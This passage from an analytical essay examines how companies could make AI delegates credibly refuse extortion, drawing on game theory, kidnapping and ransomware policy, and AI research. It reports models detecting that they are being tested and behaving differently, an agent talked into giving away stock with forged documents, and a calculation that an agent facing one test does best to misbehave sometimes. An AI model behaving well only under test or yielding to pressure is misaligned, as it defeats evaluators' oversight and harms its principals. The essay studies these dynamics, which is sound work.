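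The problem has grown since. In Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13% of the transcripts included a comment by the model that it might be in a test. In early 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have meant little. Models may also detect a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to detecting a possible test, the model behaved badly somewhat more often in some tests.

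Most developers would like their models to behave the same in tests as elsewhere. But a principal with a refusal policy may prefer a delegate that refuses threats in tests and can still give in to real ones, since this would deter threateners and still avoid the loss of 300. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Counterparties therefore can't let the principal design the tests.

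If an agent can't tell tests from deployment, testing can improve its behaviour as well as measure it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses such an agent, which is deployed only if it behaves well in every test. Suppose the agent gets 1 for behaving well once deployed, 3 for behaving badly, and nothing if it fails a test. With one test, it does best to misbehave a quarter of the time. With two tests, it does best never to misbehave, because the risk of being caught outweighs the extra gain.

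So a counterparty should hide its invented threats among ordinary business messages and keep sending them after the delegate has started work. The delegate will then have reason to suspect that a later, real threat is another test. The company would have to agree to this, and honest counterparties may dislike being indistinguishable from senders of fake threats.

### Do current models give in?

Few published tests directly measure how an AI delegate responds to threats. Some models in the surrogate-goal research seemed never to concede, but the researchers then told the models which threats to give in to. Anthropic's blackmail experiment measured how often models make threats. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when it serves their interests. This is relevant to a delegate that has announced it will refuse threats, although the paper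 deals with temptation more than fear.

The evidence about other kinds of pressure is better. In *Call Me a Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for things it should refuse, in 28,000 conversations. Standard persuasion techniques, such as appealing to authority, raised its compliance from 33% to 72%. Late in 2025, a Claude model ran a vending machine in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. The journalists talked it into giving away much of its stock, partly by showing it forged company board documents, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

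Both examples involve older models, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. But a threatener that has read about the vending machine won't assume that a shop's AI agent will resist a threat.

A direct test would be easy to build. The delegate would run a simulated company with a bank account, suppliers and a backlog of mail. Some of the mail would threaten harm ranging from trivial to ruinous. One group of delegates would have no instructions about threats, a second would have the refusal rule drafted earlier, and a third would have the rule and an action gate. The researchers would count payments, apologies, disclosures and silences as concessions, and would pay outside attackers for each one they won. A threatener would learn most from how the concession rate changes as the threatened loss grows, because a delegate that refuses when 300 is at stake may give in at 3 million.

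### What developers say their models will do

AI developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. One good reason for a threatener to take these documents seriously is that the developer wrote them for all its customers and gains nothing from misleading one extortionist.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the business that builds on the model, then the user's. Text in a document or web page has no authority by default. A message with less authority must not change how the model interprets a rule with more authority. The spec's examples of such a message include one claiming that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. A refusal policy in the business's instructions would therefore outrank a threatener's email.

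Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells the model to treat instructions from people it doesn't work for as information, and to be sceptical of claims of urgency or special authority. It relies mainly on the model's judgement, but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The model should keep to these even when it can't answer an argument for breaking them, and even if keeping to one now means that someone will later retrain the model to break it. Like a policy of refusing threats, these prohibitions don't allow any threatened consequence to justify giving in.

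The list does not include paying an extortionist. If a business tells a Claude model to refuse all threats, the model should normally follow the instruction, but under the constitution it should also weigh serious harm to others. A threatener could exploit this by threatening the business's customers instead of its website. Neither document commits the model to refusing when its principal wants to pay. The documents make it more likely that a delegate will follow its principal's policy, but give no assurance about what that policy is.

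Models also don't follow these documents perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own specifications and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve leading models on scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict, and the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of them. OpenAI's models were several times as likely to break OpenAI's own specification in the scenarios where the twelve models disagreed most.

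A threat creates that sort of conflict, because the delegate is instructed to refuse but also has a general duty to protect its principal, who will lose 300 if it refuses. The principal can reduce the conflict by stating in the delegate's instructions that the principal has considered such losses and accepts them. The threatener can then read that statement with the rest of the policy and include it in its trials.

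## Use track records, penalties and law where inspection fails

Most threateners will never test a delegate or check a signed hardware report. They may lack a copy of the delegate, the expertise to examine it, or the patience. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that already deal with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority sets the rules, and lists standards for identifying agents as still missing. A threatener who cannot inspect the delegate has to judge the principal by what it has spent, what it stands to lose, how it has behaved and what the law allows it to do.

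### What makes a signal informative

A signal is informative only if a principal whose delegate would yield is less likely to send it than one whose delegate would not. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which considers how AI developers could show good intentions, uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. When a signal is hard to fake, a principal whose delegate would yield loses more by sending it, or gains less, than other principals do.

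Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that governments use to convince each other. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. He ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he backs down, for example by making a promise that voters will punish him for breaking.

The running example shows why sinking costs is a poor way to signal refusal. Suppose a company expects one demand for 100. If its delegate is bound to refuse, the company loses 300 when the threatener doubts this and nothing when the threatener believes it, so being believed is worth 300. Being believed is worth only 100 to a company that would yield, because that is what it would otherwise pay. The yielding company would match any sum below 100 that the refusing company publicly burned, but it wouldn't match 150, so burning 150 lets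 the threatener tell them apart. But the refusing company has then spent more than it would have lost by paying the demand. Burning money therefore makes sense only for a company that has to refuse for some other reason.

Burning money also doesn't change what the company wants. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) quotes Fearon's definition of sunk costs as costs that don't affect the relative value of fighting and giving in. After burning 150, a company that is free to pay the threatener still saves 200 by paying. Tying its hands can make a company firm as well as show that it is, and costs little if no threat comes. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A company takes a similar risk, because if a threatener attacks anyway, the company will find it expensive to back down.

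Quek adds two more kinds of cost by asking when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI in 2023.

| Kind of cost | An example from AI | A version for the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: paid now, whatever happens | Building test facilities | An expensive outside review | The company still wants to pay once threatened |
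| Tied hands: paid later, only after giving in | A public commitment to test models | A penalty for any concession | Someone has to notice the concession |
| Installment: paid later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems | Yearly audits | The company can cancel them |
| Reducible: paid now, recovered by keeping the promise | Investing in more interpretable models | A deposit returned after a year without concessions | It ties up money |

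In Quek's experiments, signals of the first three kinds were more convincing than free ones only when they were expensive, but reducible costs helped even when they were low. So a small deposit might convince some threateners, but it won't necessarily make the company refuse.

A public promise binds a leader only if the audience wants him to keep it, and a company's audience may want the promise broken. Customers whose medical records are about to appear online will probably be angrier if the company refuses to pay than if it quietly pays. A financial penalty is therefore more dependable than public disapproval.

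### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose the company deposits money with a third party and forfeits it if the delegate, or anyone else acting for the company, makes any concession. When the demand for 100 arrives, refusing costs the company 300, while paying costs it 100 plus the deposit. Refusing is therefore cheaper if the deposit is more than 200.

This figure protects the company only against a demand for 100, and the threatener can ask for less. With a deposit of 250, the company would still pay any demand below 50. In general, the deposit must exceed the difference between the threatened loss and the demand, divided by the probability that someone detects the concession.

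| Demand | Threatened loss | Chance that someone detects the concession | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100% | more than 200 |
| 10 | 300 | 100% | more than 290 |
| 100 | 300 | 50% | more than 400 |
| 100 | 300 | 25% | more than 800 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 100% | more than 2,900 |

If every concession were discovered, a deposit of 300 would give the company enough reason to refuse a demand of any size backed by a threatened loss of 300. At 5% interest, the deposit would cost the company 15 a year, which is worth paying if it prevents one demand for 100 every six years. But publishing the size of the deposit also shows threateners how much harm they need to threaten.

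Outsiders may find it hard to detect a concession. A bank can see money leaving the company's account but may not know why. An auditor who reads the delegate's logs might find an apology or a disclosure it made under threat. If the company gives in by not bidding for a contract, perhaps only the company and the threatener will know.

The threatener is the best witness to a secret payment. It can return later and demand more money for keeping quiet, up to the size of the deposit, and the company should take this into account before paying. The deposit holder could also offer a reward to anyone who proves that the company made a concession. This would make payments very hard to keep secret, but a threatener that found a company willing to pay could collect the reward as well as the 100.

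The forfeited money also has to go to someone the company can't buy off. The outside firm would cancel a penalty for a small fee, but thousands of customers receiving equal shares would be hard to bargain with before a 48-hour deadline.

### How a reputation for refusing can work

A company that has refused many threats seems likely to refuse the next one. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this is hard to explain. He imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns, where a rival might open in each town. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it might frighten off the next rival. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares the market. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the 19th town is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten himself didn't find this argument convincing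 as a guide to behaviour.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, found a solution in 1982. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain prefers to fight, an ordinary chain has a reason to imitate one that does.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Suppose threateners approach a company one at a time, and each knows how the company treated the earlier ones. Some companies are firm because their delegates cannot pay. The rest are ordinary and pay or refuse as suits them. Each threatener has a deterrence threshold of 5/6.

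1. When three threateners remain, refusing the first costs an ordinary company an extra 200 and can save it at most 100 from each of the other two. It gains nothing overall, so it pays. The threatener is deterred only if it thinks there is a 5/6 chance that the company is firm.
2. When four remain, refusing the first could save 300 later, so an ordinary company sometimes refuses. It does so just often enough that a refusal raises the next threatener's belief that it is firm to 5/6.
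3. If the threatener initially thinks the company is firm with probability q, the total probability of refusal is then q divided by 5/6. This reaches 5/6, and deters the threat, when q is 25/36, or about 0.69.
4. Every three additional threateners multiply the required q by 5/6 again. With 30 still to come, it is (5/6)^10, or about 0.16.

So the first of 30 threateners will stay away if it believes that only roughly one company in six is truly firm, whereas a threatener in a single encounter would have to believe that five in six were.

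But the reputation is fragile. Once an ordinary company pays, every later threatener knows that it can pay, so giving in to the first of 30 threateners costs the company 3,000 in total. The reputation also weakens toward the end, because a company about to close, or to replace its delegate with one unconnected to the old record, has less to gain from refusing.

Threateners avoid companies they expect to refuse, so a company with a good reputation will have few threats on record. A company with no record of being threatened might be well known for its firmness or too obscure to attract threats. It might also have paid in secret, and then threateners don't have the full history that the model assumes they have.

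### When one model serves many principals

Thousands of companies may run delegates on the same model, which makes its developer rather like Selten's chain store. The 17 refusals that would satisfy the threatener in the running example could come from 17 companies in an afternoon, if those companies all use the same model, instructions and action gates.

The companies also share the damage when one gives in, because the threatener can repeat its demand to the rest. The company that pays still saves 200, so it has little reason to consider the harm to the others.

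The companies could solve this problem with a mutual fund that compensates members for attacks they suffer after refusing and never reimburses a ransom. If the fund covered slightly more than 200 of a member's 300 loss, refusing would cost that member less than paying the ransom. With 1,000 members, each would contribute about 0.2 per attack. Insurance that reimburses ransoms instead makes giving in cheaper. The fund should leave members with part of the loss, or they may neglect their security.

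A bad record is useful to threateners only if the company can't escape it. A company whose delegate has paid a ransom can register a new agent in minutes and a new company within days. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can easily replace their identities, others have reason to distrust every newcomer. They suggested identifiers that each person could obtain only once. Requiring a large deposit for each identity would also make replacing it more expensive.

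A good record can also mislead because developers update models under the same name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy on a test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Threateners should therefore attach a record to a particular version, identified by its hash, and largely start again when the version changes.

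Public registries of agents are beginning to appear. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, gives each agent an identity and lets its clients post ratings. Ratings could work for ordinary services, but an extortionist is unlikely to leave a review, whether or not it succeeded. The company could post its own refusals, but a company that gives in to threats could just as easily invent some and claim to have refused them.

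A registry of refusals would need evidence from someone who had checked that each threat was real. The mutual fund would be a good source, since it would investigate an attack before paying compensation. Each entry should also identify the model version, the instructions and the action gate. If the registry listed concessions too, it would show threateners which companies give in. Those companies would have a good reason to stay out, so joining would be stronger evidence that a company refuses threats.

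### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The best evidence about publicly known refusals to give in to threats comes from kidnapping. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists since March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) recounts that the policy began when President Nixon, answering a reporter's question at a press conference, said the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian hours later.

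*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tests whether concessions lead to more kidnappings by comparing three groups: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries known for making concessions, such as France, Germany and Italy. The paper uses a statistical model to find when the rate of kidnapping changed and to estimate how it responded to earlier concessions. Those concessions encouraged 64–87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26–57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

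Sandler told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that each hostage freed by a concession leads to roughly one more kidnapping. His earlier study with Brandt estimated two or three.

In practice, the countries' policies differed less than their reputations. Jenkins gives the share of cases that ended in a concession, whoever made it:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
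|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Other researchers found no sign that refusing to pay ransom protects a country's citizens. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Americans were the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point reached a similar conclusion about jihadist groups, which often seized whoever was within reach.

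The studies' results differ partly because they make different comparisons. The totals by nationality don't account for how many citizens of each country were living or travelling near kidnappers, so Americans could head the list even if the policy prevented many kidnappings of Americans. Brandt and colleagues avoid this problem by following each group over time, but events in one region could distort their result. Jenkins notes that after 2001 al-Qaeda kidnapped people in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets. A surge there could have raised both payments and kidnappings without the payments causing the kidnappings.

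Jenkins judges the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping to be stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits that he is "on soft ground". His caution seems right to me, because his figures show 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, only about eight a year, which makes the effect of any policy hard to detect. He thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups matters more.

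He also says refusal might fail to deter because kidnappers may not know about the policy, may not believe it, or may not care. In the 1980s, the United States made its policy harder to believe by secretly selling weapons to Iran to get hostages released from Lebanon. Some kidnappers may not care about the policy because they want publicity, which they can get without a concession, or because they expect a ransom from the victim's family or employer. In Argentina in the 1970s, when the government refused to pay, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Likewise, a threatener facing a delegate that can't pay may threaten a director or another company instead.

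Refusing to give in also endangers the hostages. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Hostility towards the United States probably explains part of the difference.

### Italy's freeze on victims' assets

Italy went beyond a promise not to pay. A law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family, so that the family couldn't raise a ransom. This resembles locking a company's money behind an action gate. Kidnapping for ransom had largely disappeared in Italy by the late 1990s, and many people credited the law.

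The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, recorded 511 kidnappings in Italy from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, but only 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year. Most of the fall therefore came before the law. They treat the freeze as only part of the explanation, along with the growth of the drug trade, and give more weight to politics and policing. According to a bill in the Italian Senate, some magistrates were also freezing assets before 1991, so we can't cleanly compare the periods before and after the law.

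*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studied 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 and found that those after the law freezing families' assets were significantly shorter. But it covers only victims who survived, leaving out 28 who died, so it can't show whether the freeze made kidnappings more deadly. In an encyclopedia entry, *Ransom Kidnapping*, the same three economists write that limiting a family's ability to pay makes the crime less frequent but may affect how long it lasts and how many victims die.

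Families could also respond by not telling the police. A critic wrote in VareseNews (2007) that he had warned before the law passed that it would lead to very short, unreported kidnappings. He gave no figures, but if he was right, the official count would make the law look more successful than it was.

### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware is closer to the running example. Criminals encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. In 2021 North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying, and Florida did the same in 2022. No careful study appears to have shown that attackers now avoid those states.

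The British government proposed a broader ban in January 2025 and confirmed in July that it intended to go ahead. The ban would cover public bodies, including hospitals and schools, and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other companies would have to tell the government before paying. The ban needs legislation, but the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced in November 2025 did not include it. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have become law.

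Fewer victims now pay, even without a general ban. According to Coveware, which negotiates for victims, the share that paid fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, but the number of victims named on criminals' websites kept rising. Attacks can still be profitable at that rate, since a gang that demands 100 and gets it 23% of the time makes money if each attempt costs less than 23. Many attacks are cheap to repeat, so refusal may have to become much more common before attackers give up. A ban that covers only some organisations might push attackers towards the others, as happened in Argentina.

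### Payments nobody sees

All these policies are weaker if the target can pay secretly. In 2016 Uber paid $100,000 to hackers who had taken data on 57 million people, and disguised the payment as a reward for reporting a security flaw. The public found out a year later. Jenkins writes that in 1970 the United States considered paying for the release of an official kidnapped in Uruguay and calling the money a reward for information.

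Secrecy also harms those who really refuse. In 2014 an al-Qaeda group in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar negotiated with it. Everyone involved denied paying a ransom, but many people suspected a deal. Jenkins reports that some terrorists believed successful rescues were a cover for payment. A company that survives a threat without paying may also be disbelieved unless someone independent can confirm what happened to its money.

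### How far the comparison holds

Refusal could work better or worse for an AI delegate than for a hostage's government. Extortionists can use software to read a company's policy before choosing a target, so they are more likely than a remote armed group to know about it. They also gain little publicity from attacking an obscure website. But sending a demand costs almost nothing compared with kidnapping someone, and extortionists who send thousands at once may not check any policies. I expect a visible refusal to reduce carefully targeted threats more than mass mailings.

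The governments in these studies could also have changed their minds, and the United States secretly did. Their experience shows roughly how threateners respond to an announced refusal. It is much weaker evidence of how threateners would respond if they could confirm that nobody was able to pay.

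## Deliver the proof in time and without giving away secrets

Proof that nobody can pay will deter a threatener only if it arrives before the threatener has committed to the threat. The threatener may also refuse to look at the proof, and the company may not want to reveal everything the threatener would need to see.

### Publish before anyone asks

A proof achieves less the later it arrives. Suppose the threatener has to spend 10 on choosing a target and preparing the demand, and the company's evidence makes the threatener 80% sure that the delegate will refuse. If it sees the evidence before spending anything, its deterrence threshold is 75%, so it looks for another target. If it sees the evidence afterwards, it can't get the 10 back and the threshold has risen to 83%, so it sends the demand. Evidence no longer helps once the threatener has set the attack to start automatically.

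A company should therefore publish its proof where people choosing targets are likely to find it. But a proof published early may be out of date by the time a threat comes. A 30-day delay on changes to the action gate largely solves this. If the gate's public log shows no change under way today, the same rules will apply to any threat whose deadline falls within the next 30 days. A company that renews its proof every week will always have one that is valid for at least 23 more days.

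### The race to commit first

Committing early is so useful that both sides may do it too soon. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to anyone who has already made a credible commitment, so others gain by committing before it does. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

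What matters is what each side knows when it commits, more than the time on the clock. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems are bargaining over a resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. With a delay of five seconds, it might go like this:

| Time | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Locks in a demand for 60% | Has made no commitment |
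| 2 seconds | Sees no commitment by B | Sees no commitment by A and locks in a demand for 60% |
| 5 seconds | Still sees no commitment by B | Verifies that A has locked in 60% |
| 7 seconds | Verifies that B has locked in 60% | Can no longer back down |

Together they have demanded 120%, and neither can reduce its share.

This can happen even if both systems reason well. Suppose a clash leaves each with nothing, two unlocked systems split the resource equally, and an unlocked system accepts 40% when it faces a locked one. Locking then gains a system 10 points if the other hasn't locked and loses it 40 if it has, so locking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the other has locked is below 20%. If each system locks 20% of the time, they clash 4% of the time. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that an agent's best strategy given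 what it knows can still lead to a conflict that everyone regrets.

### Why conditional commitments are not enough

A system can be exploited if it adopts the obvious remedy, which is to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible demand. If B knows that A will withdraw, B can lock in a demand for 90% and leave A with 10%. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to keep its demand unconditional.

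A could protect itself by refusing to accept less than 40%. But this minimum is another unconditional commitment, and two minimums can also clash, as when each system thinks it deserves 55% and will accept no less. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each resolved to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair bargain. Each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

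A gentler rule is to reject unfair demands only some of the time. Someone who considers an equal split fair could accept a demand for 60% with a probability just under 5/6. The other side would then get slightly less than 50% on average, so it would do better to ask for an equal split. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* objects that the rule works only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts its demand after learning about it. An agent that has decided not to adjust to others can't be sure that they will adjust to it.

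The essay raises a similar objection to "updateless" agents, which act as they would have wanted to commit to acting before they learned the facts of the case. Such agents can avoid commitments they would later regret having made without enough thought. But an updateless agent may still ignore the other side's demand, because taking it into account would weaken its own position. If both agents do this, they are playing Chicken again.

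People sometimes bargain better than the theory suggests. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of students and other participants divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. When only responders could commit in advance, in theory they should have insisted on 10 euros, but they mostly insisted on about half. When both could commit at the same time, most again chose half, and in the later rounds almost no money was wasted.

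Equal division gave those players an obvious point to agree on. A refusal policy also provides one because it demands nothing, so two companies that refuse every threat can never clash as the two AI systems did. A company that refuses threats clashes only with a threatener that has committed itself to carrying out its threat, or with someone who disagrees about what counts as a threat. For example, a supplier may believe that its contract allows a price rise and commit itself to withholding deliveries without one. If the company's delegate treats this as a threat, deliveries stop although neither side meant to coerce the other. If the company published its rule and worked examples early, the supplier could object before committing itself.

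A waiting period could prevent other clashes. Suppose a public registry records the time of each commitment but makes the commitment binding only an hour later. Systems A and B would discover their clash before either was bound, and the one that registered later could withdraw. This helps only if neither can commit itself elsewhere, and an extortionist would have little reason to use the registry.

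Commitments may also decay. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers who first commit to incompatible offers and agree when one side's commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the final terms are. A threatener's commitment might decay because the company repairs the weakness that makes the attack possible. If the attack doesn't depend on a weakness the company can repair, and the company's gate never opens, waiting won't resolve the conflict.

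### A threatener that will not look

A threatener can avoid being deterred by committing itself without checking whether the delegate will refuse. In the running example, the company chooses whether to bind its delegate, and the threatener chooses whether to look first. A threatener that looks makes its demand only if the delegate can pay. One that doesn't look binds itself to demand 100 and to attack if the delegate refuses. Each cell shows the company's result, then the threatener's:

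| | Threatener looks first | Threatener binds itself without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Company binds its delegate to refuse | 0 / 0 | −300 / −20 |
| Company leaves its delegate free to pay | −100 / +100 | −100 / +100 |

The result depends on who commits first and whether the other side sees it:

| Order of moves | What happens | Company | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company binds its delegate, and the threatener sees this | No demand | 0 | 0 |
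| Threatener binds itself, and the company sees this | Company leaves its delegate free and pays | −100 | +100 |
| Both bind themselves before seeing the other's commitment | Demand, refusal, attack | −300 | −20 |

If neither side can see the other's choice, the threatener gains nothing by binding itself blindly. It collects 100 from a free delegate either way, but if it has bound itself blindly, it loses 20 when it meets a bound one. The company does better to bind its delegate if it expects fewer than a third of threateners to have bound themselves blindly.

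So refusing to look helps the threatener only if companies know about it and respond by leaving their delegates free to pay. If more than one company in six does so, the threatener profits.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people understand the value of deliberate ignorance. Two players each demanded part of 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. Player B first chose whether to see A's demand before making his own. If B looks, A can safely demand 99, because B would rather take 1 than nothing. If A knows that B won't look, we can expect both to ask for 50.

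When A could see whether B looked, fewer than 40% of B players avoided looking in the first round, but more than 85% did so by the end of 15 rounds. When A couldn't see this, only about 18% avoided looking on average. People can therefore learn to use ignorance strategically, but it takes time, and they mostly do it when others will notice.

An anonymous extortionist would find it hard to show that it hasn't read a company's policy. It could publish software that chooses targets and attacks them without checking their policies, but companies would still have to believe that nobody could stop the software.

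Some threateners will commit themselves even when it doesn't help them. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, proposers could only lose by committing at the same time as responders, yet many did. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which learning about the proposer's commitment made no difference to the responder's commitment. A threatener may likewise read the company's proof and carry on as before.

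Staying ignorant of the other side doesn't solve the race to commit either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an AI system could resist pressure by committing before it simulated the other side. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Even if the method protected one system from pressure, two systems using it could still lock in incompatible demands.

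### Whether to refuse a threatener that committed first

Suppose a threatener proves that its attack will start tomorrow and that only a payment of 100 from the company can stop it. Refusing will now cost the company 300 and can't change what this threatener has done.

The case for refusing anyway is that if companies paid any threatener that could prove it was already bound, every capable threatener would bind itself and send the proof. If companies always refuse, a threatener that does this loses 20. A rule without exceptions is also easier to enforce, because the gate doesn't have to check who committed first or whether dates are false.

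The objection is that this reasoning works only on threateners who consider how companies will respond. Some won't have read the policy, and others may expect companies to give in once they see the proof. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that a firm policy doesn't guarantee that the other side will choose its own policy in response.

Whether to allow the exception depends on how many threateners would attack even if refused. Suppose the exception would lead every threatener to commit first and collect 100. Then, as with any refusal policy, refusing without exception costs less if fewer than one in three threateners would attack anyway when an attack costs 300, or fewer than one in thirty when it costs 3,000.

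Automatic commitments can also go wrong by accident. Hammond and colleagues give the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also describe how, in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. An extortionist's software could similarly start an attack because a message went missing. The extortionist might want to stop the attack, but would be unable to if they had made the threat fully credible.

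### What a proof gives away

A company that lets others inspect its delegate may reveal more than its refusal policy:

- **Prices.** The delegate's instructions may say that it can pay a supplier up to 80 for something it hopes to buy for 60. A supplier that reads them will ask for 80.
- **Weaknesses.** A threatener that sees the gate's limits, the list of tools and the prompt used to recognise threats can look for ways around them.
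- **Private data.** The delegate's memory may contain customers' letters, employees' medical records or other companies' secrets, which the company may have no right to disclose.

The simplest precaution is to keep the policy separate from the secrets. The company can publish the gate's rules but keep price limits and customer records in other files and publish only the hashes of those files. It must then show that nothing in the hidden files can override the public rules. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) suggests a similar separation for AI agents, so that an agent can reveal the code that determines its strategy but not the code that holds its private information.

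Others can also draw conclusions when a principal keeps everything secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a classic result called unravelling. When people can prove what they know, those with the best news have reason to disclose it. Others then assume that anyone who stays silent has worse news, which gives the next-best group a reason to disclose too, and so on until almost nobody stays silent. The process can stop early if disclosure has downsides or if others aren't sure who can prove what they know.

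Partial disclosure can harm companies that stay silent. Suppose 90 companies in 100 have delegates that refuse, but threateners can't tell which. They make no demands, because 90% is above the threshold of 83%. Then 45 of the refusing companies publish proofs. Of the 55 silent companies, 45 would refuse and ten would pay, so the chance of refusal is only 82%. Demands against the silent companies are now slightly profitable, and most of those companies will refuse and lose 300 each.

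### Disclose only to those who accept conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that an agent should disclose private information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers to divide it, and they fight if Country 2 rejects the offer. Country 1 doesn't know how strong Country 2's army is. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would learn where it is.

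Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each country would lose 10 by fighting. Country 2 has an 80% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak, so it can expect 70 from a war if the army is strong and 30 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, so it offers only 30. If the army is strong, Country 2 rejects the offer and they fight, which leaves Country 1 with 10 on average.

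Inspectors could confirm that Country 2's army is strong, and Country 1 would then offer 70. But if Country 1 also learned where the weak point was, it could attack there and reduce what Country 2 gets by 15, to 55. That is less than Country 2 expects from the war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself to offer 75 to a strong opponent and never to attack the weak point. Country 2 then gets 75 instead of 70, and Country 1 gets 25 instead of 10. A weak country can't claim the larger share, because the inspectors would see that its army is weak.

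DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it. Without such commitments, fear of what the other side would do with the information can rule out some good agreements.

Each side's program must avoid waiting forever for the other to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which sometimes cooperates without checking. Their version uses a shared random signal so that all the programs stop checking at the same point. If the chance of cooperating without checking is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. But the program may sometimes reveal a secret to a cheat, and punishing the cheat later cannot undo the disclosure.

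A company could use conditional disclosure with a supplier or rival it expects to deal with again. It might reveal its gate's detailed rules only to parties that have bound themselves not to pass them on or use them to make threats. An anonymous extortionist wouldn't accept those terms, so to deter one, the company needs a proof it can safely show to anyone.

### Cryptography or a sealed box

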